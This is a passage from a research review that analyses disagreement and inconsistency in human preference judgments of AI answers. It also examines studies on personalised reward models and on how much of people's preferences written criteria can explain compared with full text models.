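The first part is inconsistency, and the second, s − a, is stable differences between people. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of choosing answer A over answer B. Then s − a is twice the variance of that probability across people, averaged over pairs of answers, so it is zero if everyone has the same probabilities. The split assumes that people judge the pair afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer, inconsistency will look too small. If a person's situation changes between the two sittings, any resulting change in their answer counts as inconsistency unless researchers record the new situation.

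| What the data contain | What they can show |
|---|---|
| One vote per pair, no identifiers | None of the causes separately |
| Several people's votes on each pair | Total disagreement |
| Many votes from each identified person | Tastes that a person shows across different pairs |
| The same person's votes on the same pair, twice | Inconsistency |
| The same content with different wording or order | Some effects of context |

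Even when two annotators consistently disagree, their tastes may not differ. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each would choose consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

### The same person asked twice

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a comparison site for questions about scientific literature, has the best data for separating disagreement between people from individual inconsistency. Experts judged 100 pairs of long, referenced answers from each of four fields. A second expert with a similar background agreed with the first 82% of the time. When the original experts judged the pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. Of the 18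 points of disagreement between experts, 6 are therefore individual inconsistency and 12 are stable differences between people.

Other people have been much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Only one of the answers used personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a preference to a tie. With so few pairs, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points, but even 79% would be well below 94%.

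The experts had an hour of training and judged answers in their own field, while the other participants did a half-hour online task. The two groups also judged different pairs of answers, and people are likely to be more consistent when one answer is clearly better. One group's consistency rate is therefore a poor guide to another's.

People can also be fairly consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Each annotator's repeat ratings never differed by more than one point, but agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, the annotators were rating similarity rather than preference, and allowing a one-point difference on a five-point scale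 is a lenient test of consistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM, where some people had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as cases where the person had no real preference. Because they selected only large changes, these cases don't show how common such changes are. PRISM participants also rated up to four answers together, and the same greeting may deserve a different score depending on the other answers shown.

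To measure the effect of wording, the researchers used ratings of how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. The result depends on the researchers' judgment that the requests were equivalent, and it concerns harm ratings, not choices between answers. But it suggests that some apparent inconsistency may have a measurable cause.

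### Agreement by type of task

The table applies the bound from earlier in the report to the available agreement rates. The last column gives a range for the best possible accuracy when predicting one person's choice without information about that person.

| Material | Two people agree | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare research questions | 87% | 87–93% |
| Natural science research questions | 82% | 82–90% |
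| Engineering research questions | 82% | 82–90% |
| Humanities and social science research questions | 78% | 78–87% |
| 300 pairs of chatbot answers | Almost 80% | 80–89% |
| AI-generated designs | About 58% | 58–70% |

The first four rows come from Zhao and colleagues, the fifth from *TaP* (2025), and the last from the professional designers in Zhu and colleagues' study. Raters could choose a tie in all rows but the last. Allowing ties changes the upper limits by less than a point.

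Disagreement between people doesn't explain most of the LLM judges' errors on the research questions. The best judge agreed with the experts' choices only 65% of the time. If the highest achievable agreement is between 82% and 90%, at most about half of that judge's errors were unavoidable. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers removed ties before testing the judges.

The experts in humanities and social science agreed with each other least often but with themselves most often (96%), so stable differences between them account for 18 of their 22 percentage points of disagreement. In healthcare, such differences account for only 4 of 13. This would fit with humanities questions leaving more room for taste. But with 100 pairs per field, the nine-point gap in agreement between the two fields could be due to chance, and none of these questions has an answer as easy to check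 as a sum.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports almost identical agreement for general requests, science and mathematics, and code (a weighted kappa of about 0.90 for each). However, the researchers had first kept only the three most similar labels for each pair of answers and discarded pairs where even those differed widely. Agreement would be high on any type of task after that filtering, so these figures are poor evidence of whether people disagree more on some types than others.

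The data with the most judgments per pair cover only open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". The judgments were often widely spread across the options. However, the measure of spread treats strong and weak preferences for the same answer as different, so it overstates disagreement about which answer is better.

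They also found that reward models and LLM judges matched average human ratings less well where people disagreed. Some of this is a statistical effect. When people are almost evenly split on every pair in a group, their average ratings differ little from pair to pair, so random variation hides much of the real difference between pairs. Correlations would fall even if the models judged these pairs as well as any others.

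Disagreement is probably larger on open-ended tasks, but there is little direct evidence. Liu and colleagues' human labellers did only five points worse on subjective pairs than on objective ones. A proper test would have the same people judge both kinds of task, and would keep the pairs they disagreed on.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that still included the disputed pairs. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures leave out pairs where every preference was slight.

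Predictors can be more accurate than these shares suggest. If 90% of people preferred the same answer in every pair, a panel of four would disagree 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), but a predictor could be right about a person's choice 90% of the time. The researchers found that people strongly preferred opposite answers in fewer pairs, 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

They read samples of disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

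| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the chatbot's limits | 4% | 4% |

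Length is the most common cause of disagreement here and also one of the best predictors of votes on comparison sites. The average weight on length can therefore be positive even when a sizeable group of people want shorter answers. Errors also cause disagreement, probably because some annotators notice them and others don't, so some disagreement on objective tasks comes from differences in knowledge or effort.

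Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than noise. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they assigned the causes themselves by reading the pairs, and they didn't use repeat judgments to check whether each annotator would choose the same way again. People may also be nearly indifferent between two answers that differ mainly in length, and so choose inconsistently.

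It is also hard to tell from the text which pairs people will dispute. The gap between a standard reward model's two scores was no better than chance at identifying pairs with strong opposing preferences. Models trained to predict the spread of opinions did somewhat better, with AUCs of up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

### Differences in taste between annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so researchers can look for tastes that persist across a person's choices. Movva and colleagues did this with a random-slopes model, which gives each annotator a personal weight on a feature:

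P(A preferred) = σ( α + βₐ × feature + γ × difference in word count ), where βₐ follows a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ

Here βₐ is annotator a's weight, β is the average weight and τ measures how much people differ. The researchers fitted a regression for each annotator, then combined the results with a method that accounts for the uncertainty in each person's weight. Without this adjustment, chance differences between people who made few choices would look like differences in taste.

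The table shows the five features on which annotators differed most. The last column gives the share of people whose preference is the opposite of the average. Movva and colleagues report the 18% figure, and the other shares follow from the same bell-curve assumption.

| Feature | Average weight β | Spread τ | Share with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
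| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions without ethical or political critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

On most features, people differ more in how strongly they hold a preference than in its direction. For the average annotator, increasing an answer's paragraph feature by one standard deviation lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 41%. The same increase lowers the chance to 31% for someone one standard deviation more averse to paragraphs than average, and makes almost no difference for someone one standard deviation less averse.

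Some of the spread may come from what people ask about. Annotators started their own conversations, and someone who asks for packing tips has more use for a list than someone who asks about grief. This would show up in the model as a difference in taste, although the two people might want the same layout for the same request.

### Rankings from a few votes each

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found much larger differences between people. It ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, then compared each ranking with the overall one. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The paper concludes that many users' preferences are fundamentally different from the crowd's.

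A low correlation is likely even if everyone has the same tastes. Users had an average of 59 queries each, so at one vote per query a chatbot appeared in only about six of a user's votes. As a rough calculation, suppose the chatbots' true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.7, which means that a chatbot one standard deviation above average beats an average one two thirds of the time. A strength estimated from six votes has a standard error of at least 0.9. The expected correlation between one user's estimates and the true strengths is then about

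0.7 / √(0.7² + 0.9²) = 0.61

For a user with 25 votes, it is closer to 0.4. These figures assume no differences in taste at all.

The small number of votes probably doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.04 by itself, but differences in taste don't explain it either. When Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the chatbots from the same votes using Elo ratings, a method from chess that adjusts scores a little after each result, the average correlation was 0.43. If users' preferences had nothing to do with the overall order, this correlation would also be close to zero. The Bradley–Terry method is unreliable with so little data. For example, it has no finite best estimate for a chatbot that won its only vote. Users with identical tastes could also produce a correlation of 0.43, so the Elo result doesn't show how much their tastes differ.

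The significance tests compare the average correlation with zero. A more useful comparison would be with the correlation for simulated users who all have the average tastes and cast as many votes as the real users. Even a real difference in rankings could come from users' requests rather than their tastes, since a programmer and a novelist may find different chatbots best for their work.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. They scored each person's choices on two scales of values, such as traditional (0) to secular (1), and found a wide spread within every country. Some of that spread may be chance, because each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices. If everyone chose at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular answer, most scores would still be spread between 0.2 and 0.8.

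### Predictions that use information about the person

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found that people's preferences between AI answers to dilemmas differed significantly by demographic background and level of empathy. Features of the wording, such as verbs expressing power and tentative phrasing, helped predict the differences between groups. Group averages can differ even when choices vary widely within each group, so the demographic differences don't show how much knowing someone's group would improve a prediction of their choice.

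In principle, information about the person could make preferences much easier to predict. For the experts on scientific literature, the ceiling on accuracy would rise from 82–90% to 94–97% if predictions could take into account how each expert tended to judge each pair. But a personalised model can only benefit from tastes that carry over to new pairs. An expert may consistently prefer an answer because it cites one particular paper, which wouldn't help predict the expert's other choices.

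Accounting for such tastes has improved predictions only slightly. Movva and colleagues needed 16 conversations from each annotator to get the 1.1% rise in AUC from learning each person's preference between paragraphs and lists. Knowing that preference exactly would probably add only two or three points of AUC, on the rough assumption that the feature's values follow a bell curve. Models that learn many tastes at once might gain more. Fradkin and colleagues' simulations suggest large benefits, but they assume that tastes last from one vote to the next.

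Giving a model facts about a person isn't enough to predict their preferences well either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models and an LLM judge predicted only 59–60% of strong preferences, even with the participants' personal information. A regression on features such as the relevance of the personal details reached 72.8%, using weights learned entirely from other people's choices. Its gain therefore came from learning how people in general react to personalised answers, not each participant's tastes. When participants judged such pairs again, they repeated their strong preferences 74% of the time.

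## What the unexplained part consists of

On average, reward models, which take the text as input, predict choices better than the features that Movva and colleagues discovered, and some reward models predict choices between stories far better than chance. Disagreement between people can't explain why reward models do better than the features, because neither uses information about who is choosing. The text must therefore contain something that helps predict choices and that the features miss.

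A preference may go unexplained for four reasons. Suppose a reader prefers one short story to another because its brothers talk like real brothers. The feature list may have no entry for believable dialogue, or it may have one that an LLM judge rates badly. If dialogue matters only in stories with little plot, the statistical model may be too simple to capture that, even with good ratings. Or readers may share a preference that nobody can put into words.

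Each explanation predicts a different response when researchers try to close the gap between the feature model and the reward model.

| Explanation | Add more criteria | Measure the same criteria better | Fit a flexible model to the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing dimension | Gap shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Bad measurement | Gap shrinks slightly if new criteria overlap with old ones | Gap shrinks | Little change |
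| Model too simple for interactions | Little change, unless a criterion describes the combination | Little change | Gap shrinks |
| Inarticulable preference | No change | No change | No change |

The evidence that some preferences can't be put into words is therefore that attempts to close the gap have failed, and this evidence is weak if the attempts were weak. The stronger model may also be using clues unrelated to quality. If so, removing those clues should shrink the gap.

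### Programs, written criteria and the full text

Spangher and colleagues ran most of these tests on a large scale. They collected 2.8 million texts and records of how people received them, such as whether a programmer accepted an answer on Stack Overflow, whether a conference accepted a paper, or how many upvotes a story got on Reddit. The 42 tasks cover code, mathematics, law, peer review, journalism, creative writing and humour. The texts come from ordinary human work, so the findings are only indirect evidence about choices between AI answers. AUC here measures how well predictions separate successful texts from unsuccessful ones.

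For each task, they compared three predictors:

1. Programs check things such as whether a code change passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs are arranged.
2. Written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", add qualities that a program can't check. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scores each text on each criterion as 1, 0.5, 0 or not applicable.
3. The full model is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that the researchers trained on the texts and their outcomes. They trained one version on the text alone and another on the text plus the criterion scores, and used whichever did better.

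The articulable share is the explained share of programs and criteria together, calculated from AUC with the full model as the reference. For story upvotes, it is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. The other 43% is the paper's "articulability gap". The table shows ten of the tasks.

| What the models predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
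| Code: maintainers merge a proposed change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Code: the asker accepts an answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Mathematics: the asker accepts an answer | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Mathematics: votes on answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Law: an agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Journalism: the BBC's most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
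| Peer review: a conference accepts a paper | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Peer review: citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Creative writing: story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Humour: joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

The paper puts the articulable share at 85% or more in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and at 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks can fall well outside these ranges. Medians calculated from the 28 tasks with a usable full model are 92% for code, 91% for mathematics, 88% for journalism, 86% for law, 85% for humour, 66% for creative writing and 61% for peer review.

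The paper can place humour in the less articulable group and also call it highly articulable because humour's median share is the highest in that group and only about a point below law's. Humour stands out because programs alone capture a median of only 30% of the full model's gain, compared with 85% for programs and criteria together. An LLM judge can recognise a misdirection that no simple program would detect. However, one of the strongest criteria for jokes is "virality/shareability", which comes close to asking the judge to predict upvotes. Two of the five humour tasks also concern posts that moderators removed, and removal may depend more on a forum's rules than on whether a joke is funny.

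In mathematics, only the votes on answers show a clear gap. The paper reports gaps of 8–26% across four tasks, although the AUCs for one task imply a gap of only about 5%. The 26% gap is for the votes and corresponds to 0.048 of AUC. The other three gaps are 0.024 or smaller, and the researchers don't rely on gaps of about 0.02 because their choices of judge, prompts and training data could account for them.

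Correctness was a poor predictor of the mathematics outcomes, even though it can be checked. The programs that tested it predicted which answer the asker accepted with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria did better, including one for a "brief, inevitable, clear argument". Perhaps most of the competing answers were correct, or the programs could check only part of what makes a proof correct.

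Some tasks resemble preference pairs, because people chose among answers to the same question or stories for the same prompt. When the top-scoring option differed between the full model and the criteria, people's choice matched the full model's more often, by 1.4 to 1 for accepted mathematics answers and 1.5 to 1 for story upvotes. The gap therefore affects which answer a model picks, not only its average score.

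### The search for criteria

A gap may exist only because the search for criteria stopped too early. Spangher and colleagues used four published search methods, including an autoencoder method like the one Movva and colleagues applied to preference pairs. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from rubrics, professional guides and community rules. In repeated rounds, an LLM looked at texts that the existing criteria had misjudged and proposed new criteria. They stopped when new rounds added almost nothing. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

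To estimate the value of criteria they hadn't found, the researchers used capture–recapture, a method from ecology. If nearly every fish in a biologist's latest catch belongs to a species already on the list, few common species can be left to find. Here the species are criteria. Let μ be the share of the last round's proposals that are new, and G the AUC that the search has gained. Then

AUC still to be found ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

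As an invented example, suppose a search has raised AUC by 0.03, and 40 of the 100 proposals in its last round are new. The other 60 repeat criteria already found, so those criteria make up 60% of what the search tends to propose. If the remaining 40% add no more AUC relative to their share of proposals, they can add at most 0.03 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.02.

For stories, the search had raised the criteria's AUC by 0.015, and 37% of the last proposals were new. By the formula, further searching could add another 0.009. That would bring the AUC to 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792.

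The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested it by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 points and comparing the bound with the gains from later rounds. According to the paper's main text, the bound held at all 30 points, but the detailed results in the appendix show that it held at 18. It held more often later in the searches, at 13 of 16 points from the third round onwards.

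As a harder test of the formula, the researchers ran three other published search methods separately and added the resulting criteria to their own. For stories, this raised AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, more than four times the formula's upper bound on the increase. The increase exceeded the bound on ten of thirteen tasks. The formula therefore estimates how much one search would gain by continuing, but it doesn't limit how much other criteria stated in words could add.

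Missing criteria account for a substantial part of the gap. On those thirteen tasks, the researchers' own criteria left an average of 38% of the full model's gain unexplained. Based on the published AUCs, adding the other methods' criteria reduces this to about 26%, and allowing for undiscovered criteria reduces it to 21%. The gap almost disappears for predicting the BBC's most-read articles and whether an agency changed a rule after a public comment, but it remains at 0.080 for stories and 0.118 for citations. No experts in the seven fields wrote criteria for the study, so expert criteria might reduce these gaps further.

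### Clues unrelated to quality

The full model's AUC could also be misleadingly high. Spangher and colleagues looked for spurious variables, which predict the outcome without reflecting the quality of the work, using three kinds of test:

- They scrambled the words of each text. A criterion that still predicts the outcome is probably picking up length or vocabulary, whatever its name suggests.
- They compared texts that were alike on a suspected variable, such as the year or topic, to see whether a criterion still predicted the outcome.
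- They asked an LLM whether each variable concerned the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it appeared.

To check the tests, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the tests detected the difference.

The researchers deleted some spurious material from the texts, such as automatic notices, and made some comparisons only between similar texts. To control for the remaining variables, they subtracted the part of the full model's score that those variables could predict. For stories, subtracting the part that 70 variables could predict lowered the AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's 0.665. But after the subtraction, the full model still outperformed the criteria on only three of thirteen tasks. The articulable shares above use the AUCs from before the subtraction.

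The researchers argue that the subtraction removes too much, because it also takes out any real quality that tends to accompany a spurious variable. For example, longer stories may also be better. So they also added the full model's score to a model that already had the criteria and all the spurious variables, which raised AUC by 0.099 on stories. The spurious variables they listed therefore can't explain most of the gap, at least for stories.

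The gap is harder to interpret for peer review, because part of it may be a preference that the researchers could describe but decided not to count. The spurious variables include fashionable vocabulary and unidiomatic English, which reviewers may respond to and anyone can describe. The researchers excluded these variables from the criteria, but the full model could still use them in the headline results. For acceptance decisions, the spurious variables alone reach an AUC of 0.690, higher than the criteria's 0.668.

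Timing may explain part of the gap for stories. The time and order in which people posted their stories predict upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model's. The full model receives only the text, but early and late stories may differ in recognisable ways. Accounting for timing along with the other spurious variables reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. A less strict test, which compared only stories from a similar position in the thread, reduced it by about 30%.

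The full model's predictions may also depend on what was popular in a particular period. Training it only on jokes from before 2019 and testing it on later ones reduced its lead over the criteria from 0.060 to 0.007. In the same kind of test on paper acceptance, the lead fell only from 0.156 to 0.144. The full model's advantage on jokes therefore seems to have come from patterns that soon went out of date, unlike its advantage on papers.

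### Better judges and more flexible models

The choice of LLM judge can make a large difference. On joke upvotes, programs and criteria reached an AUC of 0.752 with Gemma-4-31B as the judge and 0.679–0.699 with three other models, although the researchers had developed the criteria with Gemma. On stories, adding the weakest judge's scores to the programs raised AUC only from 0.612 to 0.619, while adding the strongest judge's scores raised it to 0.660. Researchers who rely on one weak judge could easily mistake bad measurement for a preference that can't be put into words.

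Further improvements to a good judge helped much less. Combining the scores of seven judges raised AUC by at most 0.005 on the two tasks where Spangher and colleagues tried it. Rewriting the prompts to suit each judge helped mainly in peer review. For a set of 24 criteria, it raised Gemma's AUC on acceptance decisions from 0.642 to 0.694, still 0.083 below the full model. Using finer-grained scores raised AUC by about 0.01 on jokes and stories. Bad measurement therefore seems to explain part of the gap in peer review but little of the gap on stories.

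However, all the judges were limited to reading one text at a time. LLMs and human annotators examined texts that the full model had judged correctly but the criteria had not. The paper reports that the annotators found a quality of the text itself, such as clear writing or a twist, in 62% of these cases, and novelty or its absence in 22%, although its appendix describes their reading as unfinished. A judge that sees a single joke can't know how many other jokes have used the same pun. When the researchers asked Gemma whether regular readers would find each joke cheap or overused, it flagged 99% of them.

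The full model had trained on thousands of texts of the same kind, so it could learn which ideas were common. The researchers count this knowledge as part of what people absorb from a community. But people can name novelty and describe what it means, so this suggests that novelty was measured badly more than that people have a preference they can't put into words. Giving the judge similar texts for comparison might improve the measurement.

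Interactions between the existing criteria explain little of the gap on most tasks. Replacing the logistic regression with decision trees, neural networks or other flexible models didn't improve the predictions. Fitting separate models to subfields, such as horror and comedy, didn't help on any of eight tasks. For stories, an attempt to reconstruct the full model's scores from the criterion scores reached a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the real scores, and the part it couldn't reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap. The reconstruction should have worked much better if the full model were only combining the same criteria in a more complex way.

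Moderators' decisions to remove posts are an exception. For four Reddit communities combined, programs and criteria had an AUC of 0.606, while the full model reached 0.889. But for r/books, one of the four, a model fitted to that community alone reached 0.837 with just programs and criteria. Much of the apparent gap comes from combining communities with different rules, which one set of weights can't fit.

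### What a short description keeps

Spangher and colleagues also tested whether words could convey the missing information in stories. An LLM wrote a 60-word description of each story without access to its upvote count, and the researchers trained a text model on the descriptions instead of the stories. With all 76,867 training stories, the descriptions gave an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore kept 77% of the full text's lead over the criteria.

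To check whether the descriptions helped because they contained the LLM's opinion of the story, the researchers rewrote them as plot summaries with no evaluative language. In a smaller test with 6,000 stories, this lowered AUC only from 0.746 to 0.741.

Most of what the criteria missed on stories can therefore be predicted from a plain account of what happens. Nobody has stated the rule for getting from such an account to a prediction, and the model had to learn it from tens of thousands of examples. In this sense, a preference can be inarticulable even when every relevant fact about the story is easy to describe. The remaining 23% can be predicted only from the text itself, and may depend on qualities such as rhythm and voice.

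A similar test on citations suggests that the criteria leave out things an LLM can judge. When the researchers asked the judge whether each paper would be highly cited, without giving it any criteria, its answers had an AUC of 0.835. Combining those answers with the criteria raised the AUC to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. The judge may have recognized some famous papers from its training, which would make this weaker evidence. The researchers also point out that the judge answered only yes or no, without reasons, so the result doesn't show that anyone can state what makes a paper likely to be cited.

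The gap doesn't seem to come from the full model learning the tastes of particular people. Users of a mathematics forum can offer a bounty for a good answer. The full model's lead in predicting who received the bounty was 0.029 when the person offering it also appeared in the model's training data, and 0.032 when they didn't.

Gaps tend to be larger for outcomes that combine more people's judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues relate this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group and can't fully write down as rules. But vote counts and citations probably depend more on timing and exposure than an editor's decision does, which could produce the same pattern.

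The researchers write that they have only ruled out competing explanations, and they use the word "gap" to avoid claiming that they measured tacit knowledge. For most tasks, they have one overall outcome per text and no record of individual judgments, so they can't separate a shared but unstated preference from variation between the people who judged the text.

### Ratings by the people who choose

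Some qualities may be missing from feature lists because only the person choosing can judge them. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a game in which a person and an AI partner work together to catch moving targets. Each of the 287 participants played with two partners, rated both on eight statements such as "The bot was fun to play with", and then chose the one they preferred. Each participant did this once with few targets on the screen and once with many.

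The researchers fitted feature models to these choices. One model used objective measures, including both players' scores, the difference between them, and how often the AI took a target the person was chasing. It predicted 62% of held-out choices both with few targets and with many. A model based on the person's own ratings predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. AUC was 0.70 with few targets and 0.67 with many for the objective measures, and 0.91 in both cases for the ratings. With the ratings as the reference, the objective measures have an explained share of 41–49% on AUC and 35–39% on accuracy.

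Participants' preferences may have shaped their ratings. They rated the partners before naming a favourite, but they had already played with both and may have made up their minds. Someone who liked a partner for any reason would probably also rate it as more fun and more of a teammate. Rating how much fun a partner was is also close to choosing a favourite. The 81–84% figure therefore probably overstates how much these qualities explain.

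The choices between partners avoid this problem because the researchers had programmed the partners' behaviour. One partner ignored what the person was doing and went after the best targets. When targets were scarce, it helped produce the highest team scores, yet people chose it in only 20% of its comparisons. When targets were plentiful, they chose it in 23%. People evidently cared about something besides performance. Mayer and colleagues suggest that they wanted to contribute and wanted a partner that respected their intentions. Researchers could measure both in a game, but a list limited to scores would omit them.

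*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots, found a similar difference between the user's view and an outsider's. It covered 314 conversations, half about an emotional experience and half about a factual topic. After each one, the user rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked it and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. Three outsiders also rated 50 of the emotional conversations and 46 of the factual ones.

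| Who rated the similarity of style | Correlation with the user's preference, emotional | Correlation with the user's preference, factual |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Outsiders | −0.19 | 0.19 |

Neither of the outsiders' correlations differs significantly from zero. The contrast could mean that a style feels familiar to the user in a way outsiders can't see. In one conversation about a surprise party, the chatbot responded enthusiastically and the user replied warmly. The user gave the similarity of style the highest score, while the outsiders' scores averaged 2.67.

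But the objection about ratings applies here too, because the same person rated both qualities in one questionnaire, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have given high marks for everything. Users' ratings of the chatbot's empathy and engagingness were also strongly correlated with preference, at 0.74 and 0.80. Outsiders' ratings avoid this problem but are noisy, since the outsiders' agreement with each other was below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If agreement was 0.25 and three raters' scores were averaged, a true correlation of 0.7 would show up as about 0.5. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, unless agreement was much lower than 0.25.

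Numaya and colleagues also told the chatbots to match the user's style in some conversations and to use a different style in others, and gave them no instruction about style in the rest. Comparing how much users liked the conversations in these three conditions would be a better test of whether similarity matters, because the instructions were given before the conversation, so the user's opinion of it couldn't have affected them.

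Written explanations let people name a quality that isn't on any questionnaire. Some annotators for Community Alignment explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with features that their method had discovered without using the explanations. An LLM judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features on which the two answers differed most, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive for the pair.

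Some of the 60.4% must therefore be accidental. If 33.3% of the explanations with no real match still match by accident, the share m with a real match satisfies m + (1 − m) × 33.3% = 60.4%, so m is about 41%. The other 59% or so may give reasons that the features don't cover, or may be too short or vague to match anything. Movva and colleagues also warn that people struggle to describe their own reasoning, so even an explanation that matches a feature may not be the real reason for the choice.

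Naming a quality also doesn't always improve predictions. Readers had described what the criteria missed, and Spangher and colleagues added those descriptions as new criteria. The gap shrank on only six of fifteen tasks, by at most 0.025 in AUC.
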